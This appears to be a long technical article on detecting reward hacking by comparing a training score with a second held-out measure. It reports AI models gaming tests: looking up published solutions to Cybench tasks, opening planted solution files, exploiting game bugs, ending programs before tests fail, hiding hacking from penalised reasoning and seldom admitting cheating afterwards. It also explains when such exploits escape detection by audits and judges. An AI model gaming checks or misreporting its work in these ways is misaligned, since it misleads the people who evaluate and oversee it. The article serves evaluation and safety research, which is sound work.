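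In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although one pair of runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cited the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Penalising the reasoning makes it part of the training metric and therefore less useful as an independent check.

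### One run measured in several ways

Small open experiments show how much the choice of measure can matter. *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument* trained a half-billion-parameter model on 100 GSM8K problems, using one random seed per run. The model had to put its final answer between tags, and the author could reward this format or look for the answer in several ways.

| Reward | Measure | Before | After |
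|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format | Correct format | 43.8% | 100% |
| Correct format | Last number is the right answer | 22.8% | 2.5% |
| Right answer, under a lenient rule | The same rule | 37.7% | 49.8% |
| Right answer, under a lenient rule | Last number is the right answer | 25.8% | 33.5% |
| Right answer, under a lenient rule | Correct format | 39.0% | 6.2% |
| Last number is the right answer | The same rule, sampled answers | 26.5% | 32.5% |
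| Last number is the right answer | A language model's verdict, most likely answers | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The first run is a clear case of hacking if the aim was to solve problems. Most of the drop in accuracy came by step 20, when the format was correct 96.8% of the time and accuracy had fallen to 6%, so an evaluator who began testing then would have missed the onset. In the second run, accuracy improved on both measures while the format deteriorated, which is harmless unless other software needs the tags.

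In the third run, the model's score appears to rise or fall depending on how it was tested. Chance could explain the apparent fall, which was measured on 50 problems, of which the model solved 23 before training and 16 after. If the two results were independent, the difference of 14 percentage points would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

The two measures also took answers from the model in different ways. Sampling chooses each word randomly from the likely ones, while greedy decoding always chooses the most likely. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, another small experiment, accuracy rose from 69% to 84% with greedy answers and from 50% to 89% with sampled ones. If the reward had used sampled answers and the sibling measure greedy ones, the gap would have grown by 24 points without any exploit.

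The Wordle experiment shows that even a sensible second measure may leave out part of the goal. After seven attempts to produce a lasting hack through reinforcement learning failed, the author trained the model to imitate a script that farmed tile points. The strongest resulting model solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53.0%. But its score on a measure that also rewarded quick solutions fell from 0.245 to 0.207, because it took more turns. An evaluator who tracked only the share of games solved would have chosen this model over the original. An earlier candidate had also passed the author's test for hacking, but not when the author repeated it.

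## When an exploit raises both scores

A sibling measure can reveal an exploit only if the exploit gains fewer points there than on the training metric. A table of stored answers doesn't help on programs that aren't in it, but other exploits work on many tests at once. Exploit transfer is the share of an exploit's gain on the training metric that also appears on the sibling measure. When transfer is high, both scores rise together, so comparing them doesn't reveal the exploit.

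### What remains in the gap

Suppose an exploit adds h points to the training metric and a share r of them to the sibling measure. The gap then grows by

h − rh = (1 − r)h

If h is 10 and r is 0.8, the training metric rises by 10 points and the sibling by 8, so the gap grows by only 2. In the earlier worked example, with 500 questions per test, the standard error of such a change was about 4 points, so an evaluator could not distinguish a 2-point change from chance. The exploit would have to add 8/(1 − 0.8) = 40 points to the training metric for the gap to grow by two standard errors, or 8 points.

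| Exploit transfer (r) | Growth of the gap from a 10-point exploit | Exploit needed for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 16 points |
| 0.8 | 2 points | 40 points |
| 0.9 | 1 point | 80 points |
| 1 | 0 points | No exploit is large enough |

Longer tests would reduce the standard error, but they would need many questions. In that example, each of the four scores would need about 8,600 fresh questions to bring the standard error down to 1 point, so that a 2-point gap would equal two standard errors. If r is 1, no number of questions is enough.

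Even a cautious evaluator who ignores the training metric and relies only on the sibling measure would report an 8-point improvement in an ability that has not changed.

The check probably becomes weaker the longer developers rely on it. If they fix every exploit that produces a visible gap, the exploits that survive will tend to be those that raise both scores by similar amounts. A small gap late in a project is then less reassuring than the same gap at the start.

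### A higher correlation for the wrong reason

In the earlier example of two mathematics tests, one model in ten learned an exploit worth 15 points on one test, and the correlation between the tests fell from 0.60 to 0.45. An exploit that works on both tests can have the opposite effect. If the standard deviation is 5 points on each test and the exploit adds 15 points to one and 15r to the other, the correlation becomes

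(15 + 20.25r) / √[(25 + 20.25)(25 + 20.25r²)]

Here 15 is the tests' original covariance (0.60 × 25), and 20.25 is again the variance the exploit adds to the first test.

| Exploit transfer (r) | Gap for a model that uses the exploit | Correlation between the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No exploit | 0 points | 0.60 |
| 0 | 15 points | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 points | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 3 points | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 points | 0.78 |

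In this example, any transfer above about 0.3 raises the correlation. The mathematics tests' correlations with reading tests fall at the same time, as in the earlier example. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, the two mathematics tests now have better convergent and discriminant validity, although the only change is that some models exploit both tests. An evaluator who picks the sibling measure with the highest correlation may be picking the one that shares the most exploits.

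### How two measures come to share an exploit

The most obvious way for an exploit to raise both scores is through a shared answer format. A model that can spot the right option from its wording will gain points on any multiple-choice test with similar clues. In Desai and colleagues' data, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did.

Two sets of tests can also omit the same cases, which is how some heuristics passed both the visible and the hidden tests in EvilGenie.

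If two benchmarks take their questions from the same exams or websites, material that a model has memorised or practised will help on both. On SpecBench, drawing both sets of tests from the same source hid about half of the gap between the two scores for Claude Opus 4.6's C compiler.

An exploit can also raise both scores when a language model judges the answers. A judge that sees a problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, tends to reward whatever looks correct. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on GSM8K problems with such judges, in 12 pairings of model and judge. Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy on held-out problems rose by at most 4 points in any pairing, and in several it fell steeply. The judges still accepted a growing share of the held-out answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this. In one, acceptance rose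 from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. One answer that the strongest judge wrongly accepted was a fluent solution in which every step was right except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted at least 76%. Each model trained against only one judge, so these figures don't measure whether an answer that fools one judge would fool another. But if fluent wrong answers can fool all of them, a second judge of the same type is a risky sibling measure. Wang compared the final number with the reference answer, which gives no credit for fluency.

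Judges can also share an exploit through the instructions they follow. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger judges from different companies then marked the same answers against the same lists. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of newly earned credit on medical questions that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the training judge's score and the panel's score rose almost in parallel.

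The second run would have passed a check based on the gap. But strong judges who compared answers without the lists preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, which raised their scores on the lists, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These judges are language models too and may have their own biases, such as preferring shorter answers. The medical model did keep improving on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, although HealthBench also grades answers against lists of criteria.

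### Answers on the internet

An agent that can search the web may find the solution to a task instead of working it out. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark made from past hacking contests. In each task, an agent must find a hidden string by exploiting a flaw in a practice system. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without any sign of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Nearly all the attempts to cheat included a web search for published solutions.

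Searching for published solutions would raise scores on both Cybench and a second test built from other past contests, because those contests would have published solutions too. If the searches added 15 points to each score, bringing both to 41.5%, an evaluator would see no gap. The searches would not help on tasks with no published solution.

The difference of 15 points probably overstates how much the models gained by cheating. When the researchers added an instruction not to look up the answer, the share of tasks solved without cheating rose to 36.0%, so the models must have been looking up some solutions they could have found themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without the instruction, only 8 of them honestly, and 20 with it, all honestly. Comparing the average scores with and without the instruction suggests that cheating added roughly 6 points.

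These figures call for caution because each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance. The researchers also counted a search as cheating based on what the agent was looking for, even if it found nothing, and agents that didn't receive the added instruction hadn't been told not to search. A pass that relied on a published solution is still poor evidence of hacking skill, even if no rule prohibited the search.

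How far this exploit transfers depends on the agent and on how much of each test is online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested web-searching agents on six medical benchmarks and found leaked answers to all six. One agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, but 3% in MedQA and 1% in MedXpertQA. Gemini Deep Research, by contrast, opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. After finding an answer, Tongyi's agent was right more than 95% of the time on most of the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues still estimate that this inflated total scores by no more than 4%, presumably because the agent could have answered many of the questions anyway.

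### Ensembles of reward models

Using several measures should help if they make different mistakes. Researchers first tested this idea as a way to prevent hacking, by training language models against a group of reward models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models from the same pretrained model and on the same data, changing only the random seed. The reward was either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment, as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment. With best-of-n sampling, both methods removed over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

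Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models of similar accuracy on ordinary test data. They then selected the answers that one reward model scored highest. Other reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated these answers, while those from different runs scored them significantly lower. Models from one run start with the same learned features, and fine-tuning on the same preferences probably leaves many of these in place, so the models are likely to make the same scoring errors.

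Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore did better. On a summarisation task, they selected summaries that beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models.

Some hacks still raised the score from every reward model in the ensemble. When the reward was for helpfulness, about half of the trained model's answers were lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual consistency. An ensemble can signal uncertainty only when its members disagree. Here the answers were far from anything in the training data, and all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

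The choice of evaluator mattered for the same reason. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the trained models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, which had not seen that data. PaLM 2's scores showed more hacking. Shared training data can therefore be enough to make a second measure miss some of the hacking.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

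Later studies directly measured how much the errors of different language models overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more of their errors in common.

A vote among many models can therefore do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

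A formula from survey statistics shows how much such overlap costs. Suppose k measures have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n independent measures it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent measures:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five measures with an error correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent measures. Adding more measures with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.7. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to panels of language model judges.

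| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

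Kohli's judges had to say whether one sentence followed from another, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02%. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, so the task alone doesn't cause everyone to make the same errors.

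Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier models and small open ones was only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel has the highest effective number. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less than the 93.3% of the three frontier models alone, because the weaker judges also made more errors.

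These correlations come from ordinary answers and may not predict whether an exploit that a model learns in training also raises the other score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less as reinforcement learning went on, which suggests that some of the exploits a model learns are specific to the reward model it was trained on. However, the model also learned to favor lists, which every reward model in the ensemble rewarded.

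Averaging more sibling measures reduces noise but not transfer. If each of five siblings gains 80% of an exploit's points, so does their average, and a 10-point exploit still adds only 2 points to the gap. In the worked example, noise in the training metric would leave a standard error of about 2.8 points even with unlimited siblings. Averaging can also hide the evidence from a sibling that doesn't share the exploit. If four siblings gain all 10 points and the fifth gains none, the average gap is 2 points, while the gap for the fifth alone is 10.

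### Examining the work itself

An evaluator who suspects that the same exploit raises both scores can examine the system's actions instead of comparing the scores. For example, if an agent searches for a published solution, the search appears in the record of its actions regardless of how it affects the scores.

Such audits take a lot of work. Kouremetis and colleagues examined 1,518 records, with about 111 messages in each. They ran a language model over every record, but had noticed that it missed signs of cheating in records of more than 100 messages, so they also used a program to search for suspicious patterns. When the program flagged something the model had not, they had the model check again, and a person reviewed any remaining disagreements. Earlier audits had reported cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The new figures are much higher partly because the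 definition of cheating was broader and the agents had no instruction against it.

CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI systems, warns that reading every record by hand can take too long to be practical and that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If 1% of runs involve cheating, an evaluator who reads 50 at random has a 61% chance of seeing none of it. CAISI built a language model tool to search its own evaluation logs, and people then checked each case of successful cheating that the tool flagged.

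Asking the model whether it cheated takes less work but is unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI tested for cheating on its cybersecurity tasks attempted it. When researchers asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time. They also often didn't mention it in their reasoning. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes capability results, which delays publication.

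After an audit finds cheating, evaluators have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half of the time. Counting the detected cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure helps avoid overstating ability, but it underrates a model that could have done the task honestly, as Claude Opus 4.8 often could on Cybench.

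A score can be inflated even when the record shows nothing suspicious. A model that recalls a memorized answer takes no unusual action, and a fluent solution with a wrong last line looks legitimate until someone checks the arithmetic. If another language model checks it, that model may make the same mistake as the judge that scored the solution.

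## How to choose the second measure

If the second measure is too similar to the training metric, the same exploits will work on both, but if it is too different, the two scores will diverge even when the model has learned the capability without reward hacking. How similar the two measures should be depends on which exploits the evaluator expects.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) compared public benchmarks with three kinds of second test, each less similar to the original: the same questions reworded, new questions in the same style, and a different benchmark for the same skill. The researchers deliberately trained models on benchmark questions to see which comparisons revealed the training. Among the GSM8K models that the reworded questions exposed, the estimated score inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when measured with new questions. If the new questions revealed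 all of the inflation, the reworded ones revealed about 44% of it (1/2.28), and the remaining 56% or so carried over to the reworded test as exploit transfer.

A different benchmark caused the opposite problem. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its MathQA result, but comparing GSM8K with new questions in the same style showed no significant excess. The researchers suspect the gap came from the format, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA required it to choose an option immediately.

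The trade-off can be written as a ratio:

(1 − r)h / √(s² + SE²)

As before, h is an exploit's points and r is its transfer. The symbol s is how much the gap varies among honest models, and SE is the standard error. The table uses invented values, with h = 20 and SE = 3.

| Sibling | Transfer (r) | Variation among honest models (s) | Exploit points in the gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 0.9 | 1 point | 2 | 0.6 |
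| Moderately different | 0.3 | 4 points | 14 | 2.8 |
| Very different | 0.1 | 12 points | 18 | 1.5 |

The very different second measure reveals the most points gained through exploits, but the gap between the two measures varies so much among honest models that an 18-point gap would not be unusual.

### Criteria for a candidate

Evaluators need to decide what ability the score should represent before they can judge a candidate for the second measure. Koretz and Béguin describe an official panel that considered using NAEP to check state test results. The panel concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, partly because the two differ in format and difficulty. Koretz and Béguin object that this confuses the design of the state test with the ability it is meant to measure. If nobody cares about the format, a gain that depends on it is a reason for doubt.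 By the same reasoning, Phi-2's 36-point gap is a reason for doubt unless the claim is about solving problems with room to reason.

| Criterion | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Same intended ability | Honest learning raises only one score |
| Different answer format | Tricks for one format raise both scores |
| Different scorer | Answers that fool one scorer also fool the other |
| Different source of questions | Memorised or practised material helps on both |
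| Familiar skills in new combinations | Narrow solutions pass both |
| No role in training or selection | The sibling becomes part of the training metric |
| Enough questions | Chance hides a divergence or produces a false one |
| Room above current scores | A ceiling holds the sibling down while the training metric rises |

These criteria conflict, because changing the format, scorer or source can also change the ability tested. An evaluator who changes everything at once will struggle to explain a divergence, so it is usually better to change only the features that an exploit would probably use. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared concept, which suggests changing the format and the scorer first.

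Even a measure kept out of training may need other checks alongside it. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote benchmarks and revised them to make them harder for two "solver" models. The agent could succeed by targeting those models' particular weaknesses, so the researchers also tested Nemotron, a model whose results the agent never saw. On one benchmark, written with detailed human guidance, the solvers scored 43.5 and 51.2 and Nemotron scored 39.1, so the difficulty was not specific to the solvers.

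But the agent could also have made the tasks impossible, which would have lowered every model's score, including Nemotron's. Adding more solvers could not have revealed this exploit, so Li and colleagues required the agent to supply a reference solution that scored at least 0.9 and had a language model review each benchmark for errors.

### Testing a candidate before relying on it

The second measure should track the training metric in models that nobody has optimised for that metric. Dekoninck and colleagues use 20 reference models to estimate the normal relationship. To estimate a model's expected score on the public benchmark, they find its rank among the reference models on the second test and take the benchmark score at the same rank, using a smooth curve between the known points. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the second test, so its expected benchmark score is 37%, but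 it scores 72%. The inflation is 35 points, although subtracting the second test score from the benchmark score gives only 12.

Repeatedly resampling both the questions and the reference models gives an estimate of the uncertainty. The result still depends on the reference models' scores being genuine, because inflated scores raise the expected score and make hacking harder to detect. Testing each reference model against the others revealed four cases of inflated scores on particular benchmarks.

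This step need not require much new testing, because Desai and colleagues have released the answers of 53 models to their 56 benchmarks. They suggest that developers of a new test run some of the same models on it. Two measures that agree across models may still diverge during training, so an evaluator should also track both through a training run with no known exploit.

The candidate must then separate models with known hacks from honest ones. Dekoninck and colleagues tested 61 models they had trained on benchmark questions, 46 on the original wording and 15 on paraphrases. Reworded questions exposed 41 of the 46, and new questions exposed 60 of the 61. They had trained the models on only half of each benchmark, so they could use the other half to measure the true score inflation, and their estimates matched it closely (R² = 0.94). But all 61 models had trained on benchmark questions, so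 the experiment measured sensitivity, not the false alarm rate.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on 103 coding problems in an environment with known loopholes, such as ending the program before any test could fail. It also trained control models in a version with the loopholes closed. An evaluator could use this design to test a candidate second measure by giving it to both groups and checking whether its scores separate them.

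Controls that improve honestly would be more useful than the ones in this study, because the sibling has to distinguish hacking from real progress. The tests in this environment were deliberately wrong, so honest programs presumably failed them and earned little reward. The groups also need to be large. The study trained four or five models per condition, and even if a sibling flagged all five hacked models, its sensitivity could be as low as 48% (the lower end of a 95% interval).

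### Environments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can also plant a shortcut and automatically record whether a model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with TextArena, a collection of text-based games. The modified version, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, gives the model a simulated file system alongside each game. Some files are harmless, while others offer a way to cheat. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the model can find the list of winning moves, or learn from the source code that the game allows it to put a larger disk on a smaller one.

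| Planted shortcut | What counts as a hack | Games | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file with the solution | Opening it | 13 | 12.7% |
| A bug in the game | Exploiting it | 5 | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | Opening it | 8 | 17.5% |
| A file that adds text to what the opponent reads | Writing to it | 8 | 3.8% |

The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games, some of which had more than one shortcut. Each model played five series of three games in every setting, and a series counted as hacked if the model used a shortcut at least once. The average hacking rate was 17.2%. In separate experiments, most models hacked more often when the games were harder, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

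The software records each hack, and these records can be used as labels to test a second measure. An obvious candidate is the win rate on the same games with the planted files removed. Roth and colleagues instead report how often models won the games in which they did not hack. That figure may overstate ability, because models hack more on hard games, so the remaining games tend to be easier. Replaying every game without the planted files would avoid this bias.

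The labels can also be wrong, because a model may open a file while exploring, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident.

*BAITBENCH* puts the shortcuts in the data. An agent writes a program that predicts a target from 50 numerical features and tries to improve the program's score on a public test set. The researchers then score the program on held-out data without the shortcut.

In one task, rows from the same source, such as the same user, appear in both the training data and the public test. Honest prediction can explain about 40% of the variation in the targets. Looking up other rows from the same source can explain up to 80%, but this fails on the held-out data, where all the sources are new. In another task, the public test contains near-copies of training rows. In the third, every label is a coin flip, so no honest program can score above 50% except by luck.

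Seven agents each attempted 180 versions of these tasks. Two language model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as hacked. The rate ranged from 16.3% on the coin flips to 82.5% on the task with shared sources. The gap between public and held-out scores was much larger in the hacked runs than in the others.

| Task | Verdict | Median deterioration on held-out data | Share that did worse on held-out data |
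|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Hacked | 25 points of accuracy | 96% |
| Coin flips | Not hacked | 0.5 points of accuracy | 69% |
| The other two tasks | Hacked | 1.005 (rise in typical error) | 100% |
| The other two tasks | Not hacked | 0.012 (rise in typical error) | 72% |

Most of the honest programs also did slightly worse on the held-out data, probably in part because agents kept the versions that happened to score well on the public test. If an evaluator had flagged every drop in accuracy on the coin-flip task, only about 21% of the flagged drops would have come from hacks.

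These results don't validate the gap as a detector, as the researchers acknowledge, because the judges saw the held-out scores and were told to count a large gap as evidence of hacking. To test a sibling measure properly, an evaluator needs labels from someone who has not seen its scores.

### Whether planted hacks resemble unprompted ones

How often models use planted hacks is a poor guide to how often they hack elsewhere. Before building BAITBENCH, its researchers ran five agents on a more realistic project, improving the training of a small language model. They saw no cheating, even when they told the agents that funding depended on the results. In another project, they removed the rules against specific cheats, and agents cheated in four of five runs. These pilots were small, but they suggest that the rate of hacking depends heavily on the task and the instructions.

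Models also differed in which shortcuts they used. In Hack-Verifiable TextArena, GPT-5.4 mini never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 40% of its series. Grok 4.1 Fast opened solution files in 56% of its series but never tampered with what its opponent read. A second measure that detects one type of hack may therefore be of little use for a model that uses another.

When planted hacks are used to test a second measure, the most important question is whether they work on it to the same extent as natural hacks. BAITBENCH removed each planted shortcut from the held-out data, so the shortcuts gave almost no advantage there. Natural exploits may work on both measures, so a second measure that detects every planted shortcut may still miss them. An evaluator can make the test harder by planting some exploits that should partly work on the second measure too.

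Hacks of existing benchmark flaws give a more realistic test of a candidate second measure than files labelled as solutions alone. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 tasks from popular benchmarks where models can cheat the scoring, with 3,632 records of hacks and 2,352 of legitimate attempts. The hacks range from faking a program's output to replacing parts of the system it runs on. A candidate measure passes if it separates these hacks from the legitimate attempts.

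### How repeated use spoils a sibling

Developers can end up optimizing for the second measure even if no model ever trains on its questions. If they see a low score, change the training method and test again, their choices start to fit those particular questions. This can affect which hyperparameters they use, when they stop training and which model they choose.

In an experiment reported in *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 10,000 random features with random labels, so no program could truly predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the labels in both the training data and a holdout set of 10,000 examples. The resulting program scored over 63% on both sets but only about 50% on fresh data. Comparing the training and holdout scores would have shown no gap, because the analyst had used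 the holdout to select the features.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a program is, and the algorithm compares the answers from the training and holdout sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added, which prevents the analyst from learning much about any single example.

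With a large enough holdout, the answers stay close to the truth with high probability, even if each question depends on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the holdout's size, provided that the number of failed comparisons grows no faster than the square of that size. Hardt, one of the researchers, writes in a blog article also called *The reusable holdout* (2015) that the number of permitted uses grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the number of examples would allow about four times as many uses.

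The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same population and that the analyst has no other access to the holdout. A sibling with a different format violates the first assumption, since even models that don't reward hack will score differently on it. The guarantee also covers only overfitting to the particular examples. An exploit that works on the whole population would raise the holdout score too, and the algorithm would correctly report that the two scores agree.

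Even without Thresholdout, an evaluator can reveal less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that k yes-or-no answers can produce at most 2ᵏ different histories, which limits how closely later choices can fit the holdout. Suppose a sibling has 500 independent questions. For a model chosen without using it, a standard bound on the chance that the score is more than 10 points too high is

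e^(−2 × 500 × 0.1²) = e^(−10) ≈ 0.005%

If developers have received ten yes-or-no answers about whether the gap exceeded a threshold, the bound rises by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to just under 5%. If they have seen ten exact scores, each with 501 possible values, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no assurance. These bounds are for the worst case, and ordinary reuse often does less harm, as the stable ranking of ImageNet models suggests.

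### Replacing questions and deciding who holds them

Questions need replacing when developers have seen them, when their answers have appeared online, when many decisions have depended on them, or when scores approach the maximum. But a new set may be harder or easier than the old one, which would produce a gap between the two measures even without reward hacking.

Koretz and Béguin suggest preparing several blocks of audit questions at the start. In their example, students answer all three blocks in the first year and one block in each later year. An AI evaluator could give every block to a set of honest models before training begins, then use one block at a time. Later, the evaluator can compare a used block with an unused one to see whether repeated use has inflated scores on the used block.

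They also recommend a third party with no stake in higher scores. Everyone in a school system benefits from rising scores, while an audit can only confirm or cast doubt on those gains. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest. A separate team within the company could hold the questions, but an outside organisation has less reason to choose easy ones or explain away a gap. Outside control works only if the developer cannot record the questions when the model answers them.

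### Choosing a sibling for a coding model

Suppose developers train a model to write programs and reward it for passing unit tests, which are short automatic checks of single features. They are considering three options for the second measure: more tests of the same kind, tests that combine features, and expert review of a sample of programs.

Suppose exploits have raised the pass rate by 20 percentage points, with 4 points from stored answers, 8 from code that handles only simple cases, and 8 from programs that end before any test can fail. The table uses invented but plausible figures and assumes that a program that passes the sibling also passes the visible tests.

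| | More of the same tests | Combined features | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the training metric | Very close | Same specification, harder tests | Same specification, different scorer |
| Stored answers: points kept (of 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple cases only: points kept (of 8) | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Ending early: points kept (of 8) | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Exploit transfer | 75% | 50% | 10% |
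| Exploit points in the gap | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Gap from honest mistakes | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Total gap | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Programs checked | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 5.9 points |
| Cost | Low | Moderate at first, then low | High every time |

More tests of the same kind would give a clear warning here, since the gap is 6 points with a standard error of about 1, and honest mistakes explain only 1 point. But they would miss three quarters of the inflation. If the developers then stopped the model from storing answers, exploits would account for only 1 point of this gap, although the visible score would still be 16 points too high. These tests work best as the low-effort first filter that Gabor and colleagues suggest.

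Tests that combine features reveal twice as many exploit points, but honest mistakes cause almost half of their gap, so the evaluator needs a baseline from honest models. Programs that end early still pass the combined tests because the same software runs both sets of tests. They would fail if the evaluator ran the combined tests with different software that required a result from every test. The exploit points in the gap would then rise from 10 to 18, as many as expert review reveals.

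Experts can recognise exploits that no automatic test anticipates. But if each review takes two hours, reviewing 50 programs takes 100 hours per checkpoint, and the 95% interval still extends almost 12 points to either side of the estimate. Experts also make mistakes. In a BAITBENCH check that concentrated on difficult cases, human labels agreed with each of the two judges on only 19 of 25 runs.

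The best second measure for regular use is probably the set of combined tests, run with separate software. Experts' time is better spent reviewing the programs these tests flag and a small random sample of the others.

### From a gap to an investigation

Before training starts, evaluators should write down the capability they want to measure, the score they expect on the second measure at each level of the training metric, and the size of the gap that will trigger an investigation. Otherwise it is too easy to find an innocent explanation for a gap after seeing the result.

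The threshold depends on how much the gap between the two measures grows in honest models. Suppose that when honest models gain 20 points on the training metric, the gap grows by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, including noise. If the values are normally distributed, a threshold of 7.1 points gives a 5% chance of a false alarm at a single checkpoint. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. Raising the threshold to 9.4 points reduces that chance to about 5% but misses more of the smaller exploits. Successive checkpoints resemble one another, so the real chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks would be somewhat lower with either threshold.

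Measuring at several points is still worthwhile because the onset of hacking is hard to predict. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks and found that the onset depended on the training method, chance, and the model's initial tendency to hack. Its simulator predicted the onset better than five real runs with the same method did. An evaluator therefore can't safely assume that hacking will begin at the same step as last time. To avoid spoiling the second measure, whoever holds it can record every score but tell the developers only whether the gap has crossed the threshold.

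The evaluator should check each alarm against a different kind of evidence, such as the record of the model's actions, a rerun without the suspected shortcut, or an expert's reading of the program. If the developers change the training because of what they find, they have used the second measure to make a decision, and the evaluator should count that decision towards replacing the measure.

The evaluator should also check a random sample of the runs that caused no alarm for missed hacks. Even if a careful review of 60 of these runs finds no hacking, the true rate among all the runs without an alarm could still be about 5%.
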